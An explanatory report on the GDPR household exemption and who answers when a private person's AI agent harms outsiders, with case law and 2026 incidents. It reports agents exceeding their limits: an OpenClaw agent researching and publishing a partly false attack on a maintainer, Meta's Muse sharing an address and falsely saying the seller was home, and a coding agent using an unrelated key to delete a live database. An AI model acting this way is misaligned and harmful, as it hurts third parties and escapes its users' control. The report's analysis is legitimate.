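# Who is responsible when a private person's AI agent harms someone else

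## What is a personal AI agent, and what is the household exemption?

A personal AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions for a private individual, such as sending messages, buying things or publishing posts. The household exemption is a rule of European data protection law. Under this rule, private people who handle information about others for purely personal or household purposes do not have the duties that the law places on companies and public bodies. Legislators wrote the rule in the 1990s with diaries and address books in mind. It now also matters to people who connect an agent to a mailbox containing other people's messages.

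The household exemption is part of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. The UK has its own version of the GDPR, with an exemption in almost the same words.

### Agents and chatbots

A chatbot answers a question with text generated by a large language model (a program trained on a great deal of text to predict what comes next), and nothing further happens unless the user acts on the answer. An agent combines the same kind of model with software that can act on the model's output. The software sends the model a goal and a list of tools, such as one that reads mail and one that publishes posts. The model outputs the name of a tool and the details needed to run it. The software runs the tool, adds the result to the model's input, and calls the model again. This loop continues until the output marks the task as finished or something interrupts it.

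The user usually gives the agent a goal but not the steps for reaching it. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Minding Mindful Machines* (2025), the agent's designers don't specify those steps either. Someone who asks an agent to organise a summer party has not chosen whom it will write to, or which facts about the guests it will include in the messages. Much of the legal difficulty comes from this gap between what the user asked for and what the agent did.

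Agents also keep a memory. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), by Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, explains that an agent normally "learns" by storing preferences, past exchanges and other context outside the model and using them later, rather than by retraining the model. Somebody therefore holds those records, on a company's server or on a disk at home, and they may contain a good deal about people who never used the agent.

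Some set-ups ask the user's permission before every message, while others run for hours without asking. The Dutch data protection authority warned in February 2026 that the popular agent OpenClaw could access emails, files and online accounts without prior approval, according to MLex's *Autonomous AI agents expose users to cyber dangers, Dutch data watchdog warns* (2026). Because users can often switch off approval requests, approval is better treated as a matter of degree than as a test of what counts as an agent.

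The Future of Privacy Forum traces the word "agent" back to the 1950s, and its broadest sense covers even an automatic out-of-office reply, so the word alone is of little help. The Council of Europe, a 46-member treaty organisation separate from the EU, offers a more useful approach in its draft guidelines of August 2026. *Council of Europe drafts privacy rules for AI chatbots and agents* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, under the draft, whether a system counts as an agent depends on how somebody configures it and not on any special property of the model. The same model can answer questions on one website and run a person's mailbox somewhere else, so knowing which model was involved does not settle who gave it the power to act.

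### The people and companies involved

Suppose Marta, a private person, connects an agent to her mailbox and social media accounts. She tells it to answer routine mail and occasionally post news to keep her friends up to date. Jonas, a friend, writes that he will miss her birthday party because he is starting treatment for cancer. The agent sends him a kind reply. It then publishes a post about the party on Marta's public profile, which mentions that Jonas will miss it because of his cancer treatment.

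Marta is the user, the private individual who sets up or instructs the agent for her own ends. The model developer is the organisation that trained the model, and the agent maker is whoever supplied the software or service that turns the model into an agent. Sometimes one company is both, and "developers" refers to model developers and agent makers together. A platform is an online service on which an agent acts or publishes, such as the social network, a marketplace or a code host.

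Jonas is the third party. He did not use the agent or supply any part of it, and he probably does not know that it exists. On 4 December, Ireland's Data Protection Commission warned in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026) that people who write to someone who has an agent on a private messaging account are unlikely to know that the agent exists or can access their data.

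Several people shaped the post about Jonas. The AEPD attributes an agent's behaviour to the developers who design and tune the system, the team that installs and configures it, and the user who sets the objectives and picks the tools. In a company these are usually different people, but at home Marta may both configure the agent and instruct it. How much she controls depends on where the software runs.

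If Marta subscribes to a cloud service, the company that makes the agent runs it on its own servers. Jonas's message passes through those servers, and the agent's memory and activity logs probably stay there. The company can change the agent's behaviour with an update, require confirmation before public posts, or suspend the account. Marta controls her instructions, the accounts she connects and any settings the company offers.

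Marta could instead run the agent at home. OpenClaw is the best-known example. Krebs on Security (2026), a security news site, describes it as an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and has been adopted rapidly since its release in November 2025. The agent still needs a model, which Marta can rent or download. If she rents one, her computer sends text over the internet to the model developer at each step. The developer receives Jonas's message and can refuse a request or close her account, but it cannot control the memory files or the tools on her machine. If she downloads a model and runs it on her own hardware, neither the model developer nor the agent maker can see the message or switch the agent off. The agent maker may be a group of volunteers who published the code and will never know that Marta uses it.

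Many arrangements fall in between. The AEPD mentions keeping memory in the cloud while the application stays local, and using local and outside models at once. Running software at home doesn't make it safe, as the Dutch authority said explicitly in the warning covered by PPC Land's *Dutch authority flags open-source AI agents as a Trojan horse for hackers*. But the location does affect whom Jonas can turn to. A cloud service has a company behind it that keeps records, has money and can switch the service off, while with a downloaded model he may be able to turn only to Marta.

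### The vocabulary of data protection law

Personal data are any information relating to an identified or identifiable human being. Jonas's email address qualifies, and so does the news of his illness, which the GDPR protects more strictly because it concerns health. The information need not be secret, embarrassing or stored in a database. The European Commission proposed narrowing this definition in November 2025. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported in October 2026 that the member states wanted to keep the current definition and that the European Parliament had not yet settled its position.

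Processing means almost anything one can do with personal data, including collecting, storing, consulting, altering, combining, disclosing and erasing it. An agent that opens Jonas's message only to decide whether it is urgent has processed his data, even if Marta never sees his name. The Council of Europe's drafters make a similar point about their own treaty, Convention 108+. They say a system can process personal data in its intermediate steps even when neither the first input nor the final output contains any.

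The controller is whoever decides why and how to process personal data, and most GDPR duties fall on the controller. It must have a legal ground for the processing, tell people what it does with their data, answer their requests to see or delete that data, and keep it secure. Joint controllers are two or more parties who decide the why and how together, though they don't necessarily bear equal responsibility. A processor handles the data for a controller, on its instructions. When a bakery hires a payroll bureau, the bakery is the controller and the bureau is its processor. If the bureau then uses the salary figures for its own market research, it becomes a controller for that research.

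The agent fills none of these roles. It is not a person in law, and the AEPD treats it as a means of processing, like a filing system. To work out who is responsible for what, the AEPD suggests imagining a human office assistant or an outside travel agency doing the same job with the same data. The Council of Europe's draft also says that calling a system an agent should not change the responsibilities of controllers and processors.

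A private person can be a controller, because the definition covers human beings as well as organisations. *Data subjects as controllers*, published by the IAPP (a professional association for people who work in privacy), makes this point about consumers who use chatbots, although the household exemption will often cover them. Marta decides why the agent goes through her mail, and she decides part of how it does so by choosing and configuring it. Without the exemption, she would be an obvious candidate for controller.

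The companies may also be controllers for whatever they decide. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, considered a similar set of parties in its *Statement on Smart glasses* (2026). It said the wearer, the manufacturer and the provider of a linked app or AI service can each be a controller, alone or with others, depending on who determines the purposes and means of the processing.

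It is harder to tell who is a controller and who is a processor when AI agents are involved. The UK regulator, the ICO, included uncertainty over these roles in its list of new risks in January 2026, and techUK's *New ICO Tech Futures report on agentic AI opportunities and considerations* links the problem to agents whose parts come from several companies. According to *Autonomous AI agents and the GDPR*, by the law firm Freshfields, the AEPD would typically class a company that supplies a whole agent as a service as a processor. But that assumes the customer is a controller, such as an employer, and the AEPD's guide expressly excludes domestic use of agents. The ICO's report also concerns organisations, so both documents apply to Marta only by analogy.

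### The text of the exemption and its origin

Article 2(2)(c) of the GDPR (European Union, 2016) exempts any processing of personal data "by a natural person in the course of a purely ...". A natural person is a human being, so a company or a sports club cannot use the exemption, however small it is. The word "purely" leaves little room for mixed activities, and the courts have read the whole phrase narrowly.

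Under Recital 18 of the GDPR, an exempt activity must have "no connection to a professional or commercial activity" (gdpr-info.eu, *Recital 18 Not Applicable to Personal or Household Activities*). Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law; they guide its interpretation but do not bind by themselves. Exempt activities "could include" correspondence, the holding of addresses, and social networking and other online activity within a personal or household context. The word "could" means that a post does not qualify merely because somebody made it on a social network. The GDPR still applies to those who supply the means for such activities.

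According to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *What is the household exemption?*, the exemption covers data that an individual keeps for personal, family, household or recreational purposes, as long as they do not use it in a business or make it public. The EDPB gives the example of someone who shares a photo only with a friend or relative.

Where the exemption applies, the GDPR does not bind the person using the agent at all. Marta does not have to tell Jonas that software reads his messages, and she can ignore a request for a copy of what the agent has stored about him. While the 1995 law was being drafted, the Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, accepted the exemption but wanted private people to remain bound by the general principles of the Council of Europe's 1981 data protection convention (van de Sloot, 2023, *Home is where the heart is*). The committee meant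 this as a guard against misuse, but legislators did not adopt the proposal.

That law was the Data Protection Directive, the GDPR's predecessor. Earlier national laws and the 1981 convention had no household exemption and hardly needed one, because big companies and government agencies did most automated processing. By the end of the 1980s, people had computers at home and were beginning to send email. The Commission's first proposal, in 1990, gave a personal electronic diary and a private address file as examples. Correspondence was added later in the negotiations. The final text exempted activities that were "exclusively personal or domestic" and gave letters and address records as examples, but no longer mentioned the diary.

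Van de Sloot finds two reasons for the exemption. The Commission thought that private use was unlikely to invade anyone's privacy. It also regarded household activity as part of private life, which the European Convention on Human Rights protects, so a law meant to defend privacy should not intrude there. Both reasons apply to a diary kept in a drawer. When an agent has access to Marta's mailbox, the second reason still applies because her correspondence is as private as ever, but the first is much weaker because the software can copy a sentence from a letter into a public post.

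The reasons for other drafting choices are unclear. The first proposal referred to private and personal "purposes", and Parliament had this changed to "activities" without giving a reason. Van de Sloot guesses that this was because outsiders can observe an activity more easily than a purpose. Perhaps nobody cared much at the time. In *All Quiet on the Domestic Front*, a Columbia University dissertation, Jackson calls the exemption inconsequential in 1995 but central to the later dispute over social media.

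### Duties in advance and liability afterwards

The household exemption removes a private person's data protection duties, but that person can still have to pay damages. Data protection duties apply before anything has gone wrong. A controller must secure its data even if nobody ever tries to steal it, and a regulator can order it to do so, or fine it, without waiting for a victim. A company can therefore break a security duty without harming anyone. Liability, by contrast, is an obligation to pay for damage that has already happened.

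The GDPR lets people claim compensation for damage caused by a breach of its rules. If Marta is exempt, she has no GDPR duties to breach, so Jonas cannot claim compensation from her under the GDPR.

Even when the household exemption applies, the person harmed can still rely on other laws. The EDPB reminds wearers of smart glasses that other laws, including criminal law, may apply to their recordings regardless of the exemption, and the same is true for agents. If an agent publishes a damaging falsehood, the user may be sued for defamation. A user who has an agent message someone repeatedly may be guilty of harassment. A user may also be liable for negligence if they failed to take reasonable care and caused harm that the law recognises. The details differ from country to country, but none of these rules has an exception for what people do at home.

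They are still an incomplete substitute. A defamation claim would do little for Jonas, because the post about him was true. In some legal systems he could sue over the disclosure of private facts, if he can afford to. In each case he has to find out what happened, work out who was behind it and bring a claim, after his colleagues have already read about his cancer. Nobody had to warn him beforehand that an agent was reading his messages, or give him a chance to object.

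The ICO doubts that end users can be responsible for governing agents in every case and expects that some of that responsibility may fall on suppliers, according to Inside Global Tech's *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection* (2026). But a supplier may be a company that fully controls the service or a volunteer who has no control over it, so if private users are exempt, it is unclear who owes the third party anything.

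## What harm have personal AI agents done to people who never used them?

In February 2026, an AI agent published a post attacking Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer programmer who had rejected its code. An anonymous private person had set up the agent and, by their own account, did not read the post before it went online. The case is unusually well documented because Shambaugh wrote four long posts about it and the person behind the agent eventually came forward. In other incidents that year, an agent invited a family to collect a keyboard from a seller who was out, and a woman who works as a model in Malaysia found her photographs on a dating site for agents.

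### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. People download it about 130 million times a month. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Shambaugh, 2026) describes how the library's volunteer maintainers struggled to review a surge of poor code from AI tools. The project therefore accepts new code only if a human who understands the changes takes part.

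On Tuesday 10 February, Shambaugh closed a proposal for a small speed improvement from an account called crabby-rathbun on GitHub, which hosts the project's code. An OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun was using the account. Shambaugh adds in his second post that he refused the proposal partly because he had found the improvement himself and left it open as a first exercise for new programmers. The maintainers later decided that the gain was too fragile to be worthwhile, so they would not have used the code no matter who sent it.

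The agent then went through Shambaugh's past contributions and searched the web for personal information about him. It used what it found in a post of about 1,100 words titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". In the post, the agent attributed his decision to ego, insecurity and fear of competition, and mixed invented details with real ones. It linked to the post in the project's public discussion and commented that Shambaugh's prejudice was hurting matplotlib. A second post, about "fighting" gatekeepers, included the lesson that "Research is weaponizable".

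An apology appeared on the Wednesday, but The Register's *AI bot seemingly shames developer for rejected pull request* (2026) leaves open whether the agent or its owner wrote it. The agent kept proposing code to other projects.

Shambaugh later reconstructed the timing with help from Robert Lehmann, who had worked out how to extract the agent's activity from GitHub's records. The agent was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The attack went online about eight hours into that period.

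Shambaugh's impression was that about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, mostly where people had followed a link straight to its blog. Ars Technica, a technology news site, then covered the story with quotations attributed to Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up. The site retracted the article, and its editor-in-chief, Ken Fisher, admitted that the site had broken its own policy, according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*. Readers knew whom to blame for that mistake, and the reporter apologised, but nobody had yet admitted to running MJ Rathbun.

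Shambaugh was about as well prepared as a victim could be. He recognised the author as an AI agent, so he did not have to wonder whether an obsessive stranger wanted to physically hurt him. He had already got data brokers to remove his personal information, and he had time to write a rebuttal the same day. He thinks the rebuttal worked, at least for now, but the next thousand people won't be ready.

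### The operator's account

The person who ran the agent, whom Shambaugh calls the operator, contacted him anonymously some days later, and his fourth post reproduces much of their statement. The operator described the project as a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. They ran the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which kept their personal data out of its reach. They also switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

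The operator gave the agent the broad task of finding bugs in open-source scientific projects, fixing them and submitting the fixes. They told it to schedule its own work and respond to comments. When it reported that someone had commented, they usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". They also told it to write a blog about its work so that they could follow its progress without messages. A private log would have worked just as well, but the operator chose a public blog, so anyone could read what the agent wrote about the people it dealt with.

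The agent's personality came from a text file called SOUL.md, which OpenClaw gives the model as a description of who it is. MJ Rathbun's file included the description "scientific programming God" and instructions to have strong opinions and not to stand down when right. Under the heading "The Only Real Rule", it prohibited obnoxious behaviour and leaks of private information and permitted everything else. The file contained no instruction to attack anyone. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary it was, since people usually need elaborate tricks to get a model past its safety training.

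It is unclear who wrote which lines. OpenClaw's default file contains an invitation for the agent to revise it, and the operator did not know when the lines about standing firm and free speech were added. Some spelling mistakes look human, while other passages read as if a model wrote them.

The operator denied ordering the attack or reviewing it before publication, though they also wrote "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", where the context suggests a missing "not". When the agent reported the negative reactions, the operator told it to "act more professional". They did not explain why they kept it running for six days after the attack.

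Shambaugh gives a 75% chance that the agent produced and published the attack without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an agent. His main evidence is that the agent did its research and published two posts of about a thousand words faster than a person could have, and that the operator's rambling, misspelt statement reads nothing like them. But the operator is anonymous, had good reason to play down their part, and could send the agent messages throughout the 59 hours. Shambaugh had no logs of the agent's activity beyond its public actions on GitHub.

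The round-the-clock activity is good evidence that software was running, but a one-line instruction from a person could still have prompted the attack. The software developer Willison (2026) thought that an OpenClaw agent might well publish such an attack unprompted, but that it would also be trivial to prompt one to do it. Shambaugh argues that it hardly matters which happened, because personal attacks are now easy to make and hard to trace either way. That seems right for future victims, but the difference matters a great deal for the operator, because someone who orders a defamatory post is at fault in a different way from someone who carelessly lets software publish one.

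### What each party knew and could do

Even if the operator's account is entirely true, the operator had more control than anyone else. The table shows what each party could do before and after the attack went online.

| Party | Before the post | After the post |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Chose the task, accounts, models and settings; told the agent to respond without asking | Learned of the criticism from the agent; could stop it at any time |
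| OpenClaw's makers | Wrote the software and the default personality file | Had no means of switching off a copy on someone else's machine |
| Model developers | Each saw only part of the activity | Could refuse further requests, if they connected them with the case |
| GitHub | Hosted the account and the blog | Could remove the post or suspend the account |
| Shambaugh | Knew that an agent had sent the code, but not who ran it | Could reply in public and appeal to the operator to get in touch |

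The operator's precautions mostly protected the operator. The isolated machine and separate accounts kept the operator's data safe, but also kept Shambaugh from identifying the operator. Rotating the models made it harder for any one developer to notice a pattern. There was no comparable protection for people the agent might write about, such as a rule that it ask before publishing anything about a named person.

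GitHub told The Register that its terms allow such "machine accounts" if the account holder supplies a valid email address and takes responsibility for what the account does. Under these terms somebody was responsible, but they did not help anyone find that person, and The Register got no answer from the agent's email address. The attack was gone from the blog by the time The Register covered it, though a copy remained in GitHub's records. It was unclear whether the agent, the operator or GitHub had removed the attack from the blog.

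Whether the household exemption would cover a post like this is a separate question, as is who would have to pay for the damage.

### Four kinds of harm

The harm agents do to outsiders falls roughly into four kinds: disclosure, falsehood, intrusion, and loss of money or property. A single incident often involves more than one kind. The attack on Shambaugh, for example, combined falsehood with intrusion.

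Disclosure means passing on information about someone to people who were not supposed to have it, as when Marta's agent told her readers about Jonas's cancer. Several reports of disclosure concern Muse, a personal agent that Meta released in the United States on 22 September 2026. Krištopaitytė (2026) warned in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users* that Meta's 3.9 billion users could fill Muse's memory with details about their friends, relatives and contacts. Two weeks later, Wilkins (2026) reported in *Meta's Muse AI Agent Caught Leaking Users' Intimate Personal Information* that Muse was exposing sensitive chat logs to the public and that nobody needed hacking skills to see them. People who confide in an assistant usually talk about others too, so a leaked log probably exposes those people as well as the user.

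In the best-known Muse incident, Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, let the agent handle his Facebook Marketplace listings for a day. He entered his address as the pickup location and told Muse to keep its messages to buyers "short, casual, and human". When Muse asked for permission to run a listing, he chose "Allow Always" over "Allow One Time". According to Chatbots Behaving Badly's *Muse Said He Was Home*, a detailed reconstruction by the commentator Markus Brinsa, Muse then accepted $10 for a keyboard listed at $15 and sent Robb's address to the buyer, a man named Usman.

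Usman arrived with his wife and daughter at about 9:15 in the evening. At 9:27, he received a message from Robb's account: "Yep, I'm here!" Robb was out and did not know that Usman existed. The family left at 9:38. According to Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026), which relays the Guardian's interviews with both men, Robb first wrote a message himself a full day later. Until then, Usman had believed he was dealing with Robb.

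The address was the user's, so the harm to the outsider came from a falsehood. He lost an evening, which is a slight harm. The harm would have been more serious if the agent had given a home address to a dangerous stranger or sent the family somewhere unsafe.

Robb and Meta do not quite agree about the cause. Robb says he never allowed Muse to give buyers his address or accept an offer without him, although he also blames the permission prompt for being easy to overlook. Meta replied that Muse usually asks for permission (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's Muse shared a user's address with a Marketplace buyer, he says*). In the first days it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or used ones Robb had already given (Sood, 2026, *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*). When Robb asked Muse for an explanation, it answered that it had treated the pickup location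 and his approval of automatic replies as permission to share the address. That fits the facts, but Meta's logs would be better evidence, because a model's explanation of its own behaviour is just more generated text.

Another form of falsehood is a fake identity. MoltMatch is a dating site where agents look for partners on behalf of humans. One of its most popular profiles, "June Wu", used photographs of June Chong, a freelance model in Malaysia. Chong had no agent and did not use dating apps, and she told the news agency AFP that she felt "very vulnerable". A professor whom AFP consulted thought a human had probably set up the profile, so it may be ordinary impersonation on a site built for agents. The Star's *Hot bots* (2026), which carries AFP's investigation, also describes a user named Luo who told his OpenClaw agent to join Moltbook, a social network for agents, and other platforms.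 He later found it screening potential dates for him, which seems to have gone well beyond what he had in mind.

Intrusion covers prying, unwanted contact and the use of someone's face or accounts without permission. One example is MJ Rathbun's search for personal details about Shambaugh. Willison recalls that in December 2025 the agents of AI Village, a public experiment, spammed well-known open-source programmers with "acts of kindness" that wasted their time. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* describes a case closer to Shambaugh's, in which an agent published several blog posts complaining about Wikipedia's volunteer editors after they banned it from contributing. Nobody appears to have suffered much in the last two cases, but volunteers had to spend time dealing with software that other people had set running.

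Sexualised images can do far more damage, and people can make them without an agent. Joanne Chew confronted a person who had used her face in more than a thousand deepfakes (realistic fake images or videos made with AI), many of them violent and degrading. In comments published by 404 Media, the person apologised and called it a mistake. Chew replied that the person was only sorry about getting caught. An agent could speed up such abuse by collecting photographs, generating images and posting them without further instructions. But responsibility is much easier to assign here than in Shambaugh's case, because a person who makes a thousand such images has plainly chosen to do it.

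The most serious reported intrusions came from agents that companies were running themselves. In November 2026, several campaign groups sued the leading AI companies. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that company-run agents gained access to an Australian government healthcare database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. These cases involved no private user, so the household exemption could not protect anyone, but they show what agents can do with enough access and too little supervision.

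The clearest example of lost money or property also comes from a business. In late April 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, had a problem with its login credentials. It found an access key in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume that held the company's live database, according to *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026). A private user's agent could do something similar to a folder shared with relatives or a sports club. The consumer cases above involved hardly any money. Muse agreed to take $5 off the price of Robb's keyboard, and the sale then fell through.

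### How common is such harm?

These cases show that agents can harm people who never used them, but they are a poor guide to how often it happens. An incident usually gets recorded because the victim notices the harm, works out that an agent was involved and gets someone to listen. Shambaugh had a blog and knew how OpenClaw worked, and Robb reviews technology for a living. Chong discovered her photographs on a site she had no reason to visit. Someone in Jonas's position might only notice that his colleagues had started to treat him differently. Because the person affected is often the last to find out, disclosures are probably the most under-reported of the four kinds.

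The records also repeat one another. *Incident 1373* (2026), the entry on the matplotlib case in the public AI Incident Database, lists six reports, but four are Shambaugh's own posts and a fifth is Ars Technica's retraction. The entry also lists matplotlib users and GitHub users among those allegedly harmed, although the attack was on one man. Counting reports or groups of victims would therefore be misleading.

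Summaries can also introduce errors. The OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Creates Unauthorized Dating Profiles, Raising Privacy Concerns* (2026) has an AI-generated description in which OpenClaw itself used a real person's photographs to make a fake profile. AFP's reporting was more cautious, and its expert suspected a human. A researcher who relied on the OECD entry would count the case as an agent acting on its own, which may be wrong.

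Controlled tests avoid some of these problems. A tester can fill a mailbox with invented messages, some of them confidential, and repeatedly give an agent an ordinary task such as organising a party. The tester then counts how often a confidential detail reached someone who should not have seen it. Because the tester planted the secrets, leaks are much easier to spot than in real life. Robb tried something like this on a very small scale when he told Muse to stop sharing his address and then tested the instruction with friends. Muse shared it again, so the instruction did not work reliably, but a few messages from one account can't show how often it fails.

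Even a large, careful test gives a rate only for one agent with particular settings and tasks, and that rate can change whenever a developer updates the model or rewords a permission prompt. Estimating real harm would also require knowing how many people connect their mail, what they ask their agents to do, how often they check the results and what happens after a leak.

The number of users alone isn't much help in estimating how common such harm is, either. Bot Mutiny, again citing the Guardian, puts Muse's downloads at three million within days of its release. The case of the family outside an apartment building could be a rare exception among millions of harmless errands, or one of thousands of similar cases that became known because the user had an audience. Meta could presumably search its logs for how many addresses Muse has sent to strangers. Nobody can do that for OpenClaw, because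 its copies run on hundreds of thousands of private computers.

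## When does publishing take a private person outside the exemption?

A private person loses the household exemption by putting information about someone else where anyone can read it, even if hardly anyone does. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, set this rule in 2003 in a case about a church volunteer's home page, and national courts now apply it to Facebook photos and campaign websites. A person who loses the exemption has the duties of a controller, but that alone does not make the post illegal. National law may lift some of those duties if the post counts as journalism.

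### The church volunteer's home page

Bodil Lindqvist was a maintenance worker who volunteered as a catechist in the Swedish parish of Alseda. According to the Court of Justice's *Criminal proceedings against Bodil Lindqvist* (2003), she took a computer course that included building a home page. At the end of 1998, she made web pages at home for parishioners who were preparing for confirmation. The administrator of the Swedish Church's website linked to them at her request.

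The pages introduced Lindqvist and 18 colleagues, some by full name and others by first name. She described their jobs and hobbies with mild humour and often mentioned their families or phone numbers. She also wrote that one colleague had injured her foot and was working half-time for medical reasons. Lindqvist had not told her colleagues about the pages, and she took them down as soon as she learned that some were unhappy.

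A prosecutor charged her anyway with failing to notify the data protection authority, processing sensitive data without authorisation, and transferring data abroad. A district court fined her 4,000 kronor, about €450. She appealed, and the appeal court asked the Court of Justice how to interpret the 1995 Data Protection Directive, including whether the household exemption covered a private home page open to anyone who knew its address.

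The Court of Justice said that the exemption did not apply. The directive gave correspondence and keeping address records as examples of exempt activities, and the court concluded from these that the exemption covers only what people do in the course of their private or family life. It said that this was "clearly not the case" when someone publishes data on the internet and so makes them accessible to "an indefinite number of people".

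The Court gave almost no argument for that last step, as van de Sloot points out. The European Court of Human Rights, a separate court, has long treated expressing oneself in public as part of private life. The Court of Justice could have done the same and exempted at least some public home pages.

The test depends on who could read the pages, so the Court did not ask how many people had read them. It noted elsewhere in the judgment that people would see Lindqvist's pages only if they deliberately looked for them.

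Lindqvist had also argued that a leisure page with no economic purpose was outside EU law altogether. The Swedish government thought this possible, and the advocate general, who advises the Court before it rules, agreed with her. The Commission objected that the law would then also miss the many non-commercial pages that exist to disparage particular people. The Court rejected Lindqvist's argument. The attack on Scott Shambaugh, published 23 years later on a blog with no apparent commercial purpose, is the kind of publication the Commission feared.

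### Tax records and a police video

In 2008, the Court of Justice considered the exemption again in a case about two Finnish companies, Markkinapörssi and Satamedia, that released tax data about private people on a large scale. As companies, they could not have used the exemption anyway, but the Court based its reasoning on the audience, saying the exemption clearly did not apply to activities meant to make data accessible to "an unrestricted number of people". Van de Sloot suspects that the change from "indefinite" to "unrestricted" comes from translation, since the French text still has "indefinite".

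Satamedia therefore adds little to the audience test. It matters more for its broad definition of journalism, which the Court has used ever since.

The third case again involved a private person, Sergejs Buivids. He filmed officers in a Latvian police station while making a statement in proceedings against him, and he put the video on YouTube. He said he wanted to draw attention to unlawful conduct by the police. In August 2013, Latvia's data protection agency found that he had broken the law by not telling the officers what the recording was for, and asked him to remove the video. He lost in two courts before Latvia's Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice for guidance.

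The Latvian judges were unsure whether data protection law was meant to cover a single video of public officials at work. In *Buivids* (2019), the Court of Justice held that the law covers any processing, even a single instance, and makes no exception for officials. The exemption did not apply because Buivids had published the video "without restricting access", so an indefinite number of people could watch it.

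Those words make the rule easier to apply than it was in 2003, because someone who uploads a video or writes a post can often choose who sees it. The Court did not say that a restricted video would have been exempt, but its reasoning would not have applied if Buivids had shared the video only with his family.

### Facebook settings and a yacht club

National courts have since dealt with services that let a person write for ten friends or for the whole world. In May 2020, a court in the Dutch province of Gelderland ruled on a dispute between a mother and a grandmother over photographs of the grandchildren. The youngest child had lived in the grandparents' home until April 2019, according to TAG Alliances' *The household exemption in GDPR*. After a falling-out, the mother asked several times for the pictures to come down. The police asked too, according to the law firm Schillings.

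By the time of the hearing, the grandmother had deleted all but one of the Facebook photographs. She wanted to keep a photograph of the youngest child, with whom she felt a special bond. An old picture of the mother and her children was also on Pinterest, which the grandmother said she had not used for years.

The judge accepted that a photograph on a personal Facebook page might be exempt. But nobody had shown how the grandmother had protected her accounts, and it was unclear whether a search engine could find the pictures. The judge also could not rule out that other people would pass on photographs from Facebook, according to the translation in Techdirt's *Court Tells Grandma To Delete Photos Of Grandkids On Facebook*. The GDPR therefore applied. Dutch law required permission from the children's legal representatives, which the grandmother did not have, and her emotional attachment to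 the pictures made no difference. The judge ordered her to remove them or pay €50 a day, up to a maximum that TAG Alliances gives as €1,000 and Schillings as €2,000.

This was an interim ruling by a first-instance court with few facts before it, so it carries limited weight, but it is most useful on the question of proof. Nobody had shown that the photographs were private, and the judge counted that uncertainty against the grandmother without finding that they were public. This seems reasonable, because the account holder is best able to show what the settings were. TAG Alliances thinks that restricted settings might have changed the result.

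The judge's point about other people passing on the pictures is harder to defend. Anyone who receives a photograph can pass it on, even one sent by post. If that possibility were enough to remove the exemption, ordinary correspondence would lose it too.

An English case shows the difference between closed and open publication more clearly, because the same man used both in one dispute. In Phillips v Oloffs, which the High Court decided on 17 July 2026, one member of the Greenwich Yacht Club accused a former commodore of getting a preferential rate to moor his barge, an allegation that an independent investigation had found baseless. The member pursued the matter by email, in the club's WhatsApp and Facebook groups, on posters and on a website called "barge-gate". The former commodore sued him for harassment, breach of confidence, misuse of private information and breach of the UK GDPR.

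Mrs Justice Hill held that the exemption covered the WhatsApp and Facebook activity. Her judgment described the groups as "entirely internal to the private members of the Club", according to Information Rights and Wrongs' *The extent of the purely personal and household carve-out*. The member's website was an amateur site that he had paid for himself and that had only a handful of visitors, according to 5 Essex Chambers' *Data law not always plain sailing* (2026). But anyone could open it, so the judge applied Lindqvist and held that the exemption did not cover it.

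The former commodore gained little from this. His other three claims failed without a trial. The harassment claim was not serious enough, and he had already disclosed the supposedly private information himself on a members' forum. The judge doubted that the remaining data protection claim, about the website, was worth trying alone, since English courts can stop a claim when the likely benefit does not justify the cost. 5 Essex Chambers describes this as a provisional view, while Information Rights and Wrongs calls it a ruling subject to further submissions from the parties. Either way, a court may refuse to hear a claim even when the exemption does not apply.

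### What counts as a limited audience?

These cases depend on whether the person who published the information limited who could access it, not on how many people read it. A public page with five visitors is therefore outside the exemption, as the yacht club website was. A page without a password is probably outside it too, even if its owner gives the address to only a few people, because Lindqvist's pages were open to anyone who knew the address. But the Church's website linked to hers, so a court might hesitate more over a page that no other site links to.

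A closed group with thousands of members is harder to classify. Its membership is limited, and the yacht club ruling suggests that a members-only group can be exempt even when its members discuss a bitter dispute. But the limit has to be real, and a group whose administrator lets in everyone who clicks "join" differs little from a public page.

The size of the audience may also matter in itself. The Article 29 Working Party, the EDPB's predecessor, treated a "high number of contacts" as relevant on social networks. Van de Sloot asks whether an email to 1,000 friends would still be exempt and finds no clear answer in the case law. The Court of Justice said in Lindqvist that the exemption covers private and family life, and a message to 5,000 strangers is hard to fit into either, even if someone carefully checks the membership list. A closed group that large is probably best treated as a risk.

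One Dutch court did set a number, in a family law case. In 2018, the District Court of The Hague ordered a professional influencer to stop posting about her two young children, except on private accounts with no more than 250 friends, all of whom she knew and had approved (van Mil, 2019, *Professional online influencer mother must not feature children in content*). The figure came from the children's father, who had said he would accept posts on such accounts. The court was deciding what was best for the children, so 250 is not a threshold for the household exemption. Still, a cap on numbers combined with personal approval of each reader is about as clear a limit as a social network allows.

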